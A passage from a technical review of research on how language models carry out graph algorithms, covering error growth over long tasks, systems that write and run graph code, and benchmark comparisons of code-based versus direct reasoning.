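Sinha and colleagues offer a different explanation for rising errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

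To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. Accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the whole history was correct, so length alone explains some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

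Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their puzzles, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, which fits either explanation. If self-conditioning is the cause, though, the rise in errors is not a fixed property of the architecture. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models did not show it, although making models larger did not help.

Reasoning models also completed far more additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, working without written steps, failed at four additions. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) more than 2,100. If Sinha and colleagues applied their usual 50% threshold here, GPT-5 made about one error in 3,000 steps.

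DeepSeek-R1 has a horizon of 29 steps on the swapping puzzle in one study and over 100 on the running total in the other, so the number of steps at which a model breaks down depends on the task. A running total is one number, the order of the additions doesn't affect it, and the model never has to decide what to do next. In the puzzle, the model has to choose each swap and track up to 16 positions. Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph of 140 nodes is closer to the puzzle, because it requires repeated updates to a table of 140 distances.

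Splitting a task into separate calls improves results much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The leading models of the time could reliably solve it with up to five or six disks, and six disks take 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

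Their system, MAKER, makes fresh calls to a language model for every move. Each prompt gives the rules, the standard procedure for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, which the procedure needs to determine the next one. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026), another study of long puzzles, describes a similar technique in which the model sees only the current position. It explains that leaving the history out of the prompt prevents earlier mistakes from building up there. A wrong position would still carry over to the next call, so MAKER also needs a way to catch errors.

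It does this by voting. The software keeps asking until one reply is k votes ahead of every other, and it throws away badly formatted replies because these are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p and, as a worst case, that all the wrong replies are identical. The right reply then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99% and k = 3, a vote picks the wrong move about once in a million moves, so the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle is 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 99%. Voting on complete answers could not achieve this, because the right answer has to be the most common one, and a million-step answer with 99% accuracy per step is almost never right.

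MAKER shows that unreliable steps can add up to a reliable result, even with small models that lack a reasoning mode. But Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps, and they left much of the bookkeeping to ordinary software, which stored the position, passed it on and counted the votes. With k = 4, the puzzle needs at least four million model calls, although a few lines of code can solve it, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test long execution.

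The method would also be awkward for graphs. A Hanoi position fits on a line or two, but a step of Dijkstra's algorithm needs the table of distances and the edges of the current node. Software would have to store the graph and look up those edges for every call, and once it had the graph in that form, it could run the algorithm itself.

### What training changes

Reasoning models are the best evidence that training helps, since they differ from their predecessors in their training. GrAlgoBench includes three related models that show this. DeepSeek produced Distill-Qwen-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Skywork-OR1-32B is Distill-Qwen-32B after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. Those were maths and coding problems, not graph problems. The scores are for the most common answer, averaged over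 the three task classes.

| Model | 8–15 nodes | 16–30 nodes | 31–50 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34% | 15% | 13% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 70% | 43% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 94% | 92% | 72% |

Both stages brought large gains, and the second helped most on the larger graphs. On spanning trees with 51 to 80 nodes, the three models' majority-vote scores were 0%, 6% and 40%. Above 120 nodes, the gains nearly disappeared except on enumeration, and none of the models scored more than 7% on exploration or 1% on intuition. General training in reasoning therefore raised the graph size at which the models failed from about ten nodes to several dozen.

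Guo and colleagues tried to train the skill directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions to the swapping puzzle. Each solution used the fewest possible swaps and showed every intermediate list correctly.

| Depth | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 6.2 |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 3.7 |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 1.6 |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 0.4 |
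| Over 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.2 |

The average gain beyond depth 20 was 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a limit set by the architecture. In their view, training can lower the baseline error, ε₀, but not the rate at which errors grow.

Their own formula makes that reading doubtful. Training removed almost half the failures on puzzles of up to ten swaps. If it did so by lowering ε₀, the benefit should compound over longer runs, just as errors do. A reduction big enough to explain the gain on puzzles of five or six swaps would add about ten points at 25 swaps, even if errors kept growing at the old rate. The actual gain was 1.6 points. The model seems to have learned something that helped mainly on short puzzles. Gains beyond the horizon stayed below two points with every mix of easy and hard training examples.

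In the thesis, Guo goes further and says that no amount of training can move the limit. In the paper, Guo and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the result comes from one small model and 5,000 examples and calling for tests with larger models and more data. Other evidence suggests that the limit isn't fixed. In the paper's results, o3-mini has a longer horizon than the larger o3. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the way o3-mini reasons, and a model learns its way of reasoning in training. OpenAI's GraphWalks scores also rose steeply during 2025, and that test too requires a model to keep track of a search as it goes.

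The benefits of specialised training on graph problems also transfer poorly. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested two specialised models on GraphGym, a benchmark that combines textbook graph tasks with less standard ones from the programming site LeetCode. They compared each model with the general-purpose model it was built from.

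GraphWiz is a version of Llama-2-7B trained on written solutions to graph problems, and it answers in words. It beat its base model on the textbook tasks, which resemble its training data, but not on the LeetCode tasks. On problems that combine several tasks, it improved on the base model only for graphs of 10 nodes, the size closest to its training examples.

Prompt length can explain the failure on large graphs without assuming poor learning. A GraphGym prompt for 1,000 nodes takes about 9,000 tokens, but Llama 2's context window holds only 4,096. The LeetCode result is more informative because GraphWiz does poorly there even when the graph fits.

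GCoder, which is built on Llama-3-8B, writes programs and was trained partly by reinforcement learning with feedback from running the code. It did substantially worse than its base model at every graph size, even though its training data included tasks similar to GraphGym's simpler ones. The specialised training probably weakened the base model's general coding ability. Mistakes in carrying out an algorithm can't explain the result, because an interpreter ran the programs. Both systems are small and start from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for larger models with broader training.

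## How do systems that write graph code work?

Before a system can run code on a graph problem, it has to do several jobs, such as interpreting the question and loading the graph into a program. Since 2024, several research groups have built systems that divide these jobs between language models and ordinary software. The systems differ mainly in how much help the model gets with each job.

### From question to program in four steps

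One of the simplest designs is Simple-RTC (Simple-Reasoning-Then-Coding), which Hu and colleagues published in 2025. It prompts a model for each of four steps. The table shows these steps for the first section's question about the weight of the shortest path from node 8 to node 5 in the 12-edge graph.

| Step | What the model receives | What it returns | For the sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
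| Formatting | The whole question, including the graph | The question with variables in place of data, and a fixed input and output format | "Find the shortest distance from s to t", with the input in the order: size of the graph, edges, s and t |
| Extracting | The question and the input format | A program that finds the data in the text and puts it in that format | A program that writes "10 12", then twelve lines such as "0 3 1", then "8 5" |
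| Reasoning | The restated question, without the graph | An algorithm in pseudocode (an outline of a program in no particular language) | Dijkstra's algorithm, for example |
| Coding | The restated question and the pseudocode | A Python program | A program that reads those 14 lines and prints 4 |

The interpreter runs the extraction program on the question, then runs the final program on the extracted data.

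Formatting comes first because the later steps must use the same order for the numbers. If the extraction program wrote the edges before the size of the graph but the final program read the size first, it would crash or, worse, misread the graph without warning.

The extraction program uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match text with a given format, such as three numbers between brackets. The model therefore doesn't have to copy the 36 numbers of the edge list itself, as it did in the NetworkX program in the first section. Patterns are easy to get wrong, and the prompt includes warnings about several possible problems. A question may explain its notation with a sample edge such as (i,j), which the program has to skip, and node names may contain spaces or full stops.

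The prompt for the reasoning step doesn't include the graph, so it is no longer for a thousand nodes than for ten. Separating reasoning from coding also lets a slow, expensive reasoning model design the algorithm while a cheaper model writes the code.

Simple-RTC's four steps don't include repair, but most of the other systems add a repair loop. When a program crashes, the software sends the code and the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version.

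Hu and colleagues tested Simple-RTC with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on five collections of mostly textbook problems. They compared its results with the same model's direct answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini answering directly | Simple-RTC with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 41.4% | 99.3% |
| GraphQA | 61.3% | 99.9% |
| GraphInstruct | 59.9% | 99.9% |
| GraphWiz | 51.6% | 92.7% |
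| GraphArena | 35.1% | 97.5% |

On NLGraph, Simple-RTC scored 100% on every problem type except ordering tasks by their prerequisites, where it scored 94.1%. The 41.4% average for direct answers covers eight problem types, and one of those scores looks too high. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.3% on NLGraph's maximum-flow problems but 15.0% on those in GraphInstruct and 19.3% on those in GraphWiz. If its maximum-flow score on NLGraph had been similarly low, its average would have been about 31%, and the gain from Simple-RTC would have been larger.

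One of the five NP-hard tasks in GraphArena is the travelling-salesman problem. Simple-RTC found the shortest tour for every small graph and for 95.2% of the larger ones. Direct answers were never right for the larger graphs. In its reasoning step, Simple-RTC had chosen the table-based method from the first section, which was fast enough because GraphArena's tours have at most 20 cities.

Direct answers did better on one task, the Hamiltonian-path problems in GraphWiz, which ask whether some route visits every node exactly once. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% without code, while Simple-RTC scored 42.3%. The problem is NP-hard and GraphWiz's graphs have up to 100 nodes, so many of the programs may have run out of time, whereas a model answering directly can always guess yes or no.

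### Supplying the algorithm

CodeGraph (Cai et al., 2024) leaves much less for the model to work out. Its prompt contains at least one solved example of the same task. Each example has a question about another graph, that graph's nodes or edges as Python lists, and a function that computes the answer. The model can reuse the function and only has to replace the data, so the main difficulty is copying the new graph correctly.

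Cai and colleagues tested code writing with GPT-3.5 Turbo on six basic GraphQA tasks. With one solved example, average accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 63.3% for direct answers. The gain ranged from 1.3 points for counting nodes, which the model already did well, to 58.6 points for counting edges, where accuracy rose from 34.1% to 92.7%.

In those figures, only the code prompt contained an example. When the direct prompt also contained one, its average accuracy fell to 59%. The gains from code over that direct prompt range from 5.2 points for detecting cycles to 64.4 for counting edges.

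Even with code, edge counting was only 77.0% accurate when the prompt listed each node's neighbours, compared with at least 92.8% for every other wording. This is probably because a neighbour list mentions each undirected edge twice, so a program can count it twice.

An example helps only if somebody has already solved that kind of problem. In *Pseudocode-Injection Magic*, Gong, Bian and colleagues (2025) looked for algorithms in research papers instead. In their system, PIE, a language model puts pseudocode from several papers into a common format, compares the algorithms' speed, memory use and difficulty of programming, and picks one. The model then turns the chosen pseudocode into a Python function. The software tests the function on ten graphs of fewer than 10 nodes and returns any error messages to the model, which rewrites the function if it fails a test, up to ten attempts.

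PIE's prompt never contains the graph. The function receives it in a fixed data structure, so the model doesn't have to extract it from a question. Gong and colleagues had good reason to remove this step. When they asked Llama-3-8B to count the edges in graphs of 20 to 100 nodes, it gave no right answers in any of three formats.

PIE was tested on nine tasks from GraphArena with Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. All three models scored 100% on the four polynomial-time tasks, and on the travelling salesman problem they all scored 80.2% on small graphs and 27.4% on large ones. Their scores were the same to the decimal on eight of the nine tasks, although DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Llama-3-8B. The models evidently wrote programs that behaved the same way, so on these tasks the scores measure the pseudocode rather than the model.

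The pseudocode made no difference on the polynomial-time tasks, where the models scored 100% without it. On small graphs, it raised accuracy from 31% to 98% at finding the largest set of nodes with no edges between them, and from 0% to 80% on the travelling salesman problem. Gong and colleagues explain that models without pseudocode tend to try every possibility, which takes too long. Slowness can't fully explain a score of zero on small graphs, because a program can check all 181,440 different round trips through ten cities in seconds. Some of the programs must have been wrong.

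Details in the pseudocode mattered too. Accuracy on small travelling-salesman problems fell from 80% to 64% when the researchers had a model reword the pseudocode as ordinary prose, and to 42% when they kept only the core idea.

An earlier study, *Graph Reasoning with Large Language Models via Pseudo-code Prompting* (2024), also put pseudocode into prompts, but the model had to follow it without an interpreter. This helped mainly on tasks that were hard for the models. When Gong and colleagues used that approach with Llama-3-8B to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, the model was right on 13.3% of the larger graphs, compared with 95.2% for PIE.

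### Looking up documentation and past solutions

CodeGraph and PIE both need people to provide material for each task. *GraphTeam* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for helpful material with five agents. Four are language models with different instructions, and the fifth is a search tool.

The question agent separates a question into the task, the type of graph, the graph data and the required answer format. The search agent looks through a store of solved problems for a similar one. If it finds one that is similar enough, it passes that problem's code to the coding agent. Otherwise, it passes on the closest entries from Python library documentation. The coding agent writes and runs a program, retrying up to three times. If every attempt crashes, a reasoning agent answers the question directly. An answer agent puts the result into the required format.

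GraphTeam scored 97.8% on NLGraph with GPT-4o-mini and 93.0% with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 51.4% in this study, ten points more than Hu and colleagues measured for it on the same benchmark, so the baseline depends on the details of the test. GraphTeam's average lead over the best competitor across six benchmarks is 25.85% according to the paper's abstract, but the scores support the 15.3 points given later in the text.

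Li and colleagues removed parts of GraphTeam one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Version of GraphTeam with GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy on NLGraph |
|---|---|
| Complete | 97.8% |
| Without library documentation | 96.4% |
| Without retries | 87.7% |
| Without the question agent | 79.2% |
| Without solved problems | 54.7% |
| Without the coding agent | 39.3% |

Without its store of solved problems, GraphTeam was barely better than GPT-4o-mini alone, even though it could still run code and read documentation. The store keeps the most useful solution for each type of problem in the benchmark's training set, so on NLGraph the coding agent usually had a working program for its task, much as in CodeGraph. When Hu and colleagues ran GraphTeam on GraphArena, which GraphTeam's developers had not used, it scored only 44.3%.

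Documentation can help more if the search is better. GraphTeam treats its documentation as one long list and looks for entries similar in meaning to the query. But the NetworkX documentation is a tree, with broad topics that lead to narrower ones and finally to pages on single functions. In *GraphSkill* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a language model works down this tree, following only the branches that look relevant at each level.

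With this method, 70.2% of the entries that GraphSkill retrieved were relevant, compared with 28.8% for the best similarity search. It took about nine seconds per problem, while similarity search took less than one. The extra precision is most useful when a problem combines several algorithms, such as finding groups of nodes that can all reach each other and then the shortest paths between them. A similarity search may find the page for one algorithm and miss the other.

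### Training on programs that gave the right answer

GCoder, which did worse than its base model on GraphGym in the previous section, builds this knowledge into the model itself. To train it, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 313 documents on graph algorithms from the NetworkX website. They matched each document with graphs of a suitable type, written in dozens of formats, and had GPT-4o write problems and programs for the combinations. They discarded programs that crashed or gave wrong results, added examples for tasks with too few, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder on the resulting 49,224 examples.

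A second stage, "reinforcement learning from compiler feedback", taught the models to prefer good programs to bad ones. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 programs for each problem, and software ran them all. The researchers then paired programs that gave the right answer with programs that didn't. For a right program C⁺ and a wrong program C⁻, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( β · [ log(p(C⁺)/p₀(C⁺)) − log(p(C⁻)/p₀(C⁻)) ] )

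Here p is the probability the model now gives a program, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the whole quantity is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong program to the right one. Despite the name, the signal is whether the program's answer is correct, not just whether it runs.

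On three of the harder tasks, this stage raised accuracy by 2 to 26 points, with the largest gain on shortest paths. Across 13 tasks, the Llama version of GCoder averaged 94.4% and the Qwen version 91.3%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4o writing code. Without GCoder's training, the Llama and Qwen models averaged 42.6% and 76.3%. The abstract reports a 16.42% improvement over GPT-4o, which is a relative increase equivalent to 13.3 points of accuracy.

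Zhang and colleagues generated the test problems with the same method as the training problems, which probably favoured GCoder. On four tasks missing from its training data, GCoder's accuracy was at most 20%. When the researchers added a search for similar code, accuracy rose to 100% on two of those tasks.

Rewording a task could lower accuracy as much as switching to a new task. When Hu and colleagues ran the Llama version on other benchmarks, it solved shortest-path problems with 99.3% accuracy on GraphInstruct, 92.2% on NLGraph and 21.5% on GraphWiz. On connectivity, it scored 100% in its developers' test but 36.4% on NLGraph.

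### Keeping the graph out of the prompt

In CodeGraph and GraphTeam, a model copies the graph from the question into a list, and a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. A program can instead read the graph from outside the prompt. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a network of 1.9 million nodes and 4.5 million edges. They gave GCoder the problem without the graph, and it wrote a program that loaded the graph from a text file and found the right answer. This was a single example, but it shows that prompt length need not limit graph size.

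*Zero-shot Graph Reasoning via Retrieval Augmented Framework with LLMs* (Li, Jyothi and colleagues, 2025) describes GRRAF, a system based on this separation. GRRAF stores the graph either in Neo4j, a graph database, or as a NetworkX object. If the user supplies the graph as text, a model first writes code to load it.

The model then shortens the user's question and writes a general template for the solution, with placeholders for details such as the start and end nodes. Meanwhile, ordinary software reads the names of the node and edge properties from the stored graph. This prevents mistakes such as looking up an edge's "distance" when the property is named "weight". The model uses the question, the template and these names to write the final program.

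GRRAF stops any program that runs for more than five minutes and asks the model for a faster one. If three rounds of repair don't help, the model answers directly. With GPT-4o and NetworkX, 5.4% of questions triggered a repair because the program was too slow and 2.2% because it produced an error.

Li and colleagues tested GRRAF with GPT-4o on eight of the nine GraphWiz tasks and two simpler ones, with 400 questions per task. The NetworkX version scored 100% on most of them, including shortest path and maximum flow. Its lowest score was 86.5% on subgraph matching, the NP-hard task of deciding whether one graph contains a copy of another. The program for this task could take more than a day to run on a graph of 20 nodes, so GRRAF often fell back on a direct answer. The researchers left out the Hamiltonian-path task, on which Simple-RTC did poorly, because they had no reliable answers for it.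 In a separate test, GRRAF found every shortest path on graphs of up to 10,000 nodes, with 20 questions for each size.

### Finding mistakes that don't cause a crash

Repair from error messages can't fix a program that runs normally but gives a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues had three models write graph programs without help and sorted the failures into crashes and wrong answers. All of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures were wrong answers. Of all the programs each model wrote, 19.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 32.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's gave wrong answers, while fewer than 7% crashed.

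GraphSkill finds such mistakes by testing the program on questions with known answers. Users rarely have these, so the coding model makes up a few tiny graphs, some with only three nodes, and works out the answers by reasoning directly in words. GraphSkill then runs the program on those graphs and returns any mismatches to the model for correction. This relies on models reasoning well over very small graphs, as earlier sections found. In a pilot study, all three models answered every question correctly on graphs of fewer than 10 nodes, as long as the task didn't combine several algorithms.

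The tests are less reliable when it does. On such tasks, Qwen-2.5-7B was right only 66.7% of the time even on graphs of fewer than five nodes, and a wrong expected answer could lead it to change a program that already worked. A three-node test also can't show that a program will be too slow on a large graph.

For the two larger models, repair helped only when it used tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 94.2% without repair, 94.2% with repair based only on error messages, and 96.0% with the complete system. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern. Only Qwen-2.5-7B gained from error messages alone, rising from 69.9% to 73.0%, and it reached 82.6% with the tests.

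Wang and colleagues also compared GraphSkill with three of the earlier systems on a new benchmark, ComplexGraph. The benchmark includes graphs of up to 200 nodes, graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 nodes, and composite tasks that combine two or three algorithms.

| System | Up to 200 nodes, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Up to 200 nodes, Qwen-2.5-7B | Composite, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Composite, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
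| One program, no help | 81.8% | 45.4% | 64.4% | 6.7% |
| GraphTeam | 82.7% | 64.6% | 76.7% | 55.6% |
| CodeGraph | 94.6% | 85.9% | 95.6% | 66.7% |
| PIE | 94.2% | 87.2% | 100% | 70.0% |
| GraphSkill | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 73.3% |

GraphSkill also scored 99.1% with all three models on the graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 nodes. It roughly matches CodeGraph and PIE without the documents, pseudocode or test answers that people had to provide for those two systems. System design matters most for the small model, Qwen, whose score on composite tasks rose from 6.7% to 73.3%. Qwen doesn't account for all of that gain, because DeepSeek-V3.2 searched the documentation in every GraphSkill run.

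### What near-perfect scores measure

Hu and colleagues point out that library functions can solve most of the problems in the older benchmarks. A model can score 100% on such a task by recognising the problem, loading the graph and calling the right function, so GPT-4o-mini's score of 99.3% on NLGraph doesn't show that it can devise graph algorithms.

The programs that GPT-4o wrote for GRRAF are good examples. For shortest path, maximum flow, connectivity, cycle detection, ordering by prerequisites and checking whether a graph splits into two groups with no edges inside either, a single NetworkX call does all the algorithmic work. The maximum-flow program consists of this call and a line that stores the result:

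```python
flow_value, flow_dict = nx.maximum_flow(G, 0, 8)
```

GRRAF's other version queries Neo4j and lacks that function, so GPT-4o had to write maximum flow itself in Cypher, the database's language. It attempted the Ford–Fulkerson method, which repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and sends more flow along it. But it left out the backward edges that let a later route undo part of an earlier one, so the query gives wrong answers on some graphs. Its Cypher query for ordering by prerequisites used an unsound method that Li and colleagues say works only by chance. Ford–Fulkerson needs backward edges in any language, though GPT-4o may be less proficient in Cypher than in Python.

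The results for PIE also suggest that models have memorized the standard solutions. Even Llama-3-8B needed no pseudocode for the polynomial-time tasks, and Gong and colleagues attribute this to how often these problems appear in training data. Simple-RTC also uses a textbook algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, so its success doesn't show whether the model designed the algorithm or recalled it.

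A benchmark's answer keys can come from the same library that the generated code calls. The benchmark then partly measures whether a program calls the function that the benchmark's creators chose, which was sometimes the wrong one. Hu and colleagues found that GraphWiz's answer key for subgraph matching came from a NetworkX function that accepts looser matches than the question describes.

They also found a bug in the code that generated GraphWiz's answer key for the Hamiltonian-path task. When the search reaches a dead end, it returns the text "No path found". The code treats any returned text as a result, so it stops searching. For one graph with five nodes and the edges 0–1, 0–2, 0–3, 0–4, 1–3 and 3–4, the key's answer is that no Hamiltonian path exists, although 2–0–1–3–4 is one. Hu and colleagues corrected both tasks before testing Simple-RTC, but other researchers had already trained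 and tested models on the faulty versions.

Calling a library is still the sensible way to solve a textbook problem. *Can Large Language Models Analyze Graphs like Professionals?* notes that human experts usually do the same, which lets them handle graphs of very different sizes. Testing algorithm design requires problems that no library function already solves. To test this, Hu and colleagues collected 239 problems from programming competitions, and Simple-RTC scored 33.7% on them.

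## How much accuracy does running code add?

Most of the systems in the previous section combine code with other help, such as solved examples, library documentation or repair loops, so their scores don't show how much of the gain comes from running code. A cleaner test is to give the same model the same problems twice, once to answer directly and once to answer with a program. The papers on three benchmarks, GrAlgoBench, GraphGym and GraphArena, each report such a test.

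### Graphs of 81 to 160 nodes

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on the medium-difficulty task from each of GrAlgoBench's three classes. The prompt for the code version contained the whole graph and told the model to solve the problem "using Python code only". A separate tool ran the program. The table gives pass@k followed by cons@k for the largest graphs (121 to 160 nodes).

| Task | Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
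|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | Direct | 60% / 42% | 87% / 83% | 87% / 70% |
| | Code | 92% / 88% | 90% / 88% | 99% / 99% |
| Nodes within k steps | Direct | 36% / 10% | 43% / 33% | 27% / 13% |
| | Code | 97% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree | Direct | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| | Code | 88% / 84% | 92% / 90% | 100% / 100% |

The results on graphs of 81 to 120 nodes are similar. With code, pass@k on minimum spanning trees rose from 3.3% to 100% for GPT-5-mini, from 16.6% to 98.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0% to 97.3% for Qwen3-32B. Majority-vote accuracy, averaged over all three models and tasks, rose from 34% to 97% at this size and from 28% to 94% on the larger graphs. Code helped least where direct reasoning already worked. Gemini found the heaviest triangle in most of the larger graphs without code, and code raised its pass@k by only three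 points.

The graph was in the prompt, so the models had to copy it into their programs, and GrAlgoBench's largest graphs average about 408 edges. Omitting a spanning-tree edge or changing its weight would usually make the total wrong. The high scores therefore suggest that these models can copy hundreds of edges accurately, even though they often recall edges incorrectly when they reason directly. Copying is easier because the model goes through the list once, in order, whereas carrying out an algorithm requires finding the right edge repeatedly.

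The gap between pass@k and cons@k, which is the share of problems that a model solved at least once but got wrong by majority vote, is also much smaller with code. Over the 18 combinations of model, task and size, it averaged 9.4 points without code and 1.2 points with it. Long chains of reasoning can go wrong in different places, but correct programs print the same number even when the model wrote them differently. With code, a user who asks once can expect nearly the same accuracy as one who asks several times and takes the most common answer.

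The failures also repeat on the same problems. For 10% of the problems with larger graphs, Gemini failed to find the heaviest triangle with code in all four attempts. If each attempt had an independent 88% chance of success, all four would fail on only about one problem in 5,000. Something about those particular problems must have caused Gemini's programs to fail, so asking again would be unlikely to help.

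The tests with and without code may not have used exactly the same problems. Most of the scores without code are again consistent with 30 problems per cell, but code scores such as 97.3% and 99.0% are not. GPT-5-mini's direct score on the triangle task was also 30 points higher on the larger graphs than on the smaller ones, so the sets of graphs may have differed in difficulty. Neither oddity could explain a rise from zero to 90% or more.

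### From 10 nodes to 10,000

GraphGym covers far more tasks and a much wider range of sizes. To build it, Wang and colleagues started with 40 textbook problems and 60 from LeetCode. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 combine up to four of these at a time into new tasks and write a program to solve each one. A combined task might be to remove every bridge (an edge whose loss disconnects part of the graph) and count the separate pieces. About 80% of the programs were correct at first. Human annotators tested the programs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 revised those that failed. Of 400 candidate tasks, 202 remained after all the checks.

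Models answered each task in three modes. In text mode, the prompt contained the graph and the model reasoned directly. In inline code mode, the prompt contained the graph and the model wrote a program. In file code mode, the prompt gave only a file path, and the model's program read the graph from disk. Each model gave one answer per question, and each program had 60 seconds to run.

The table shows the average exact match. Wang and colleagues averaged the models within each of six families, such as Llama and Qwen, then averaged the families. The last row is the highest score any method could have reached, calculated from the number of tasks available at each size.

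| Mode | 10 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, graph in a file | 77.7% | 74.3% | 71.4% | 46.3% |
| Code, graph in the prompt | 77.9% | 52.3% | 23.1% | 14.2% |
| Text | 66.7% | 38.8% | 19.8% | 10.4% |
| Highest possible score | 100% | 95.5% | 92.1% | 58.4% |

The highest possible score falls at 10,000 nodes because some tasks have no graphs that large. Wang and colleagues stopped generating a graph after ten minutes, and only 118 of the 202 tasks have a version with 10,000 nodes. Each task has two wordings, so 168 questions are missing. They attribute the drop in file code mode mainly to programs that ran out of time, but four models have exactly 168 errors at this size, so the missing questions evidently counted as wrong answers.

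After adjusting for the ceiling, code that loaded the graph from a file solved 78% of the available questions at each of the first three sizes and 79% at 10,000 nodes. Its accuracy barely changed as the graphs grew a thousandfold, although the tasks remaining at the largest size were slightly easier.

Text and inline code fell much further, partly because many of the largest graphs didn't fit in the prompt. Even a sparse graph of 10,000 nodes takes about 117,000 tokens, and the Qwen2.5 models accept only 32,768. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with six models and 12 tasks, choosing graph sizes to fill a set share of each model's context window. Direct reasoning from text still fell far behind file-loaded code, even though the graphs fit. When the prompt took up a tenth of the window, file-loaded code averaged 70.1% accuracy, inline code 52.8% and text 29.9%. At half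 the window, the figures were 66.7%, 17.4% and 13.9%.

### What the headline gap averages

Wang and colleagues report that code beats text by 14.3, 27.0, 27.3 and 20.2 points at the four sizes. These figures average file and inline code, which give very different results. The leads over text below are separate for each type of code. They are averaged over individual models, so they differ slightly from what the previous table implies.

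| Lead over text, in points | 10 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, graph in a file | 14.1 | 36.4 | 50.1 | 36.2 |
| Code, graph in the prompt | 14.4 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Published average | 14.3 | 27.0 | 27.3 | 20.2 |

The average gain is misleading because the benefit of code depends on how the model receives the graph. At 1,000 nodes, code adds about 50 points when the graph is in a file but only about five when it is pasted into the prompt (inline). Even that gain depends on lenient scoring, because an inline answer can count as correct even if the program misread the graph. If the program must also read the graph correctly, the inline average over all sizes falls from 39.0% to 24.5%, below the 28.5% that the same models averaged in text mode.

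File-loaded code beat text in all 60 comparisons, which cover 15 models at four graph sizes. Wang and colleagues report this result for code in general, but inline code lost nine of the 60, including all four with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model. The average of the two code modes won 59 and lost one, scoring 84.6% against 84.8% for text with Gemma on 10-node graphs.

| Model | 10 nodes (file / inline / text) | 1,000 nodes (file / inline / text) |
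|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86% / 90% / 84% | 79% / 43% / 34% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% / 84% / 85% | 78% / 12% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% / 90% / 83% | 79% / 21% / 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66% / 73% / 28% | 60% / 15% / 10% |

On 10-node graphs, the average gain comes largely from models such as Llama-3.3-70B, which write good programs but reason poorly in words. The method made little difference at this size for the three stronger models in the table, which scored 83% to 90% with every method. Most of their remaining errors therefore probably came from misunderstanding the task or from faulty answer keys, rather than from mistakes in carrying out an algorithm.

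Some of the gain may also come from formatting. Qwen2.5-72B had the largest difference between code and text of any model, 37.4 points over all sizes, but in text mode it scored below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It also scored below the smaller model in the context-window test, where Wang and colleagues suggested that its long, hedged replies did not fit the required answer format well. If the same explanation applies here, its text score understates its reasoning, and the difference overstates what code added.

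Code remained more accurate than text when tasks combined several problems. On tasks built from a single problem, the two code modes averaged 58.2%, compared with 33.5% for text. On tasks built from four, they averaged 38.2%, compared with 21.0% for text. The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 17, but code still solved nearly twice as many tasks. An interpreter can't prevent a model from misreading a long instruction or connecting its parts in the wrong order.

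### Why inline code did better in GrAlgoBench

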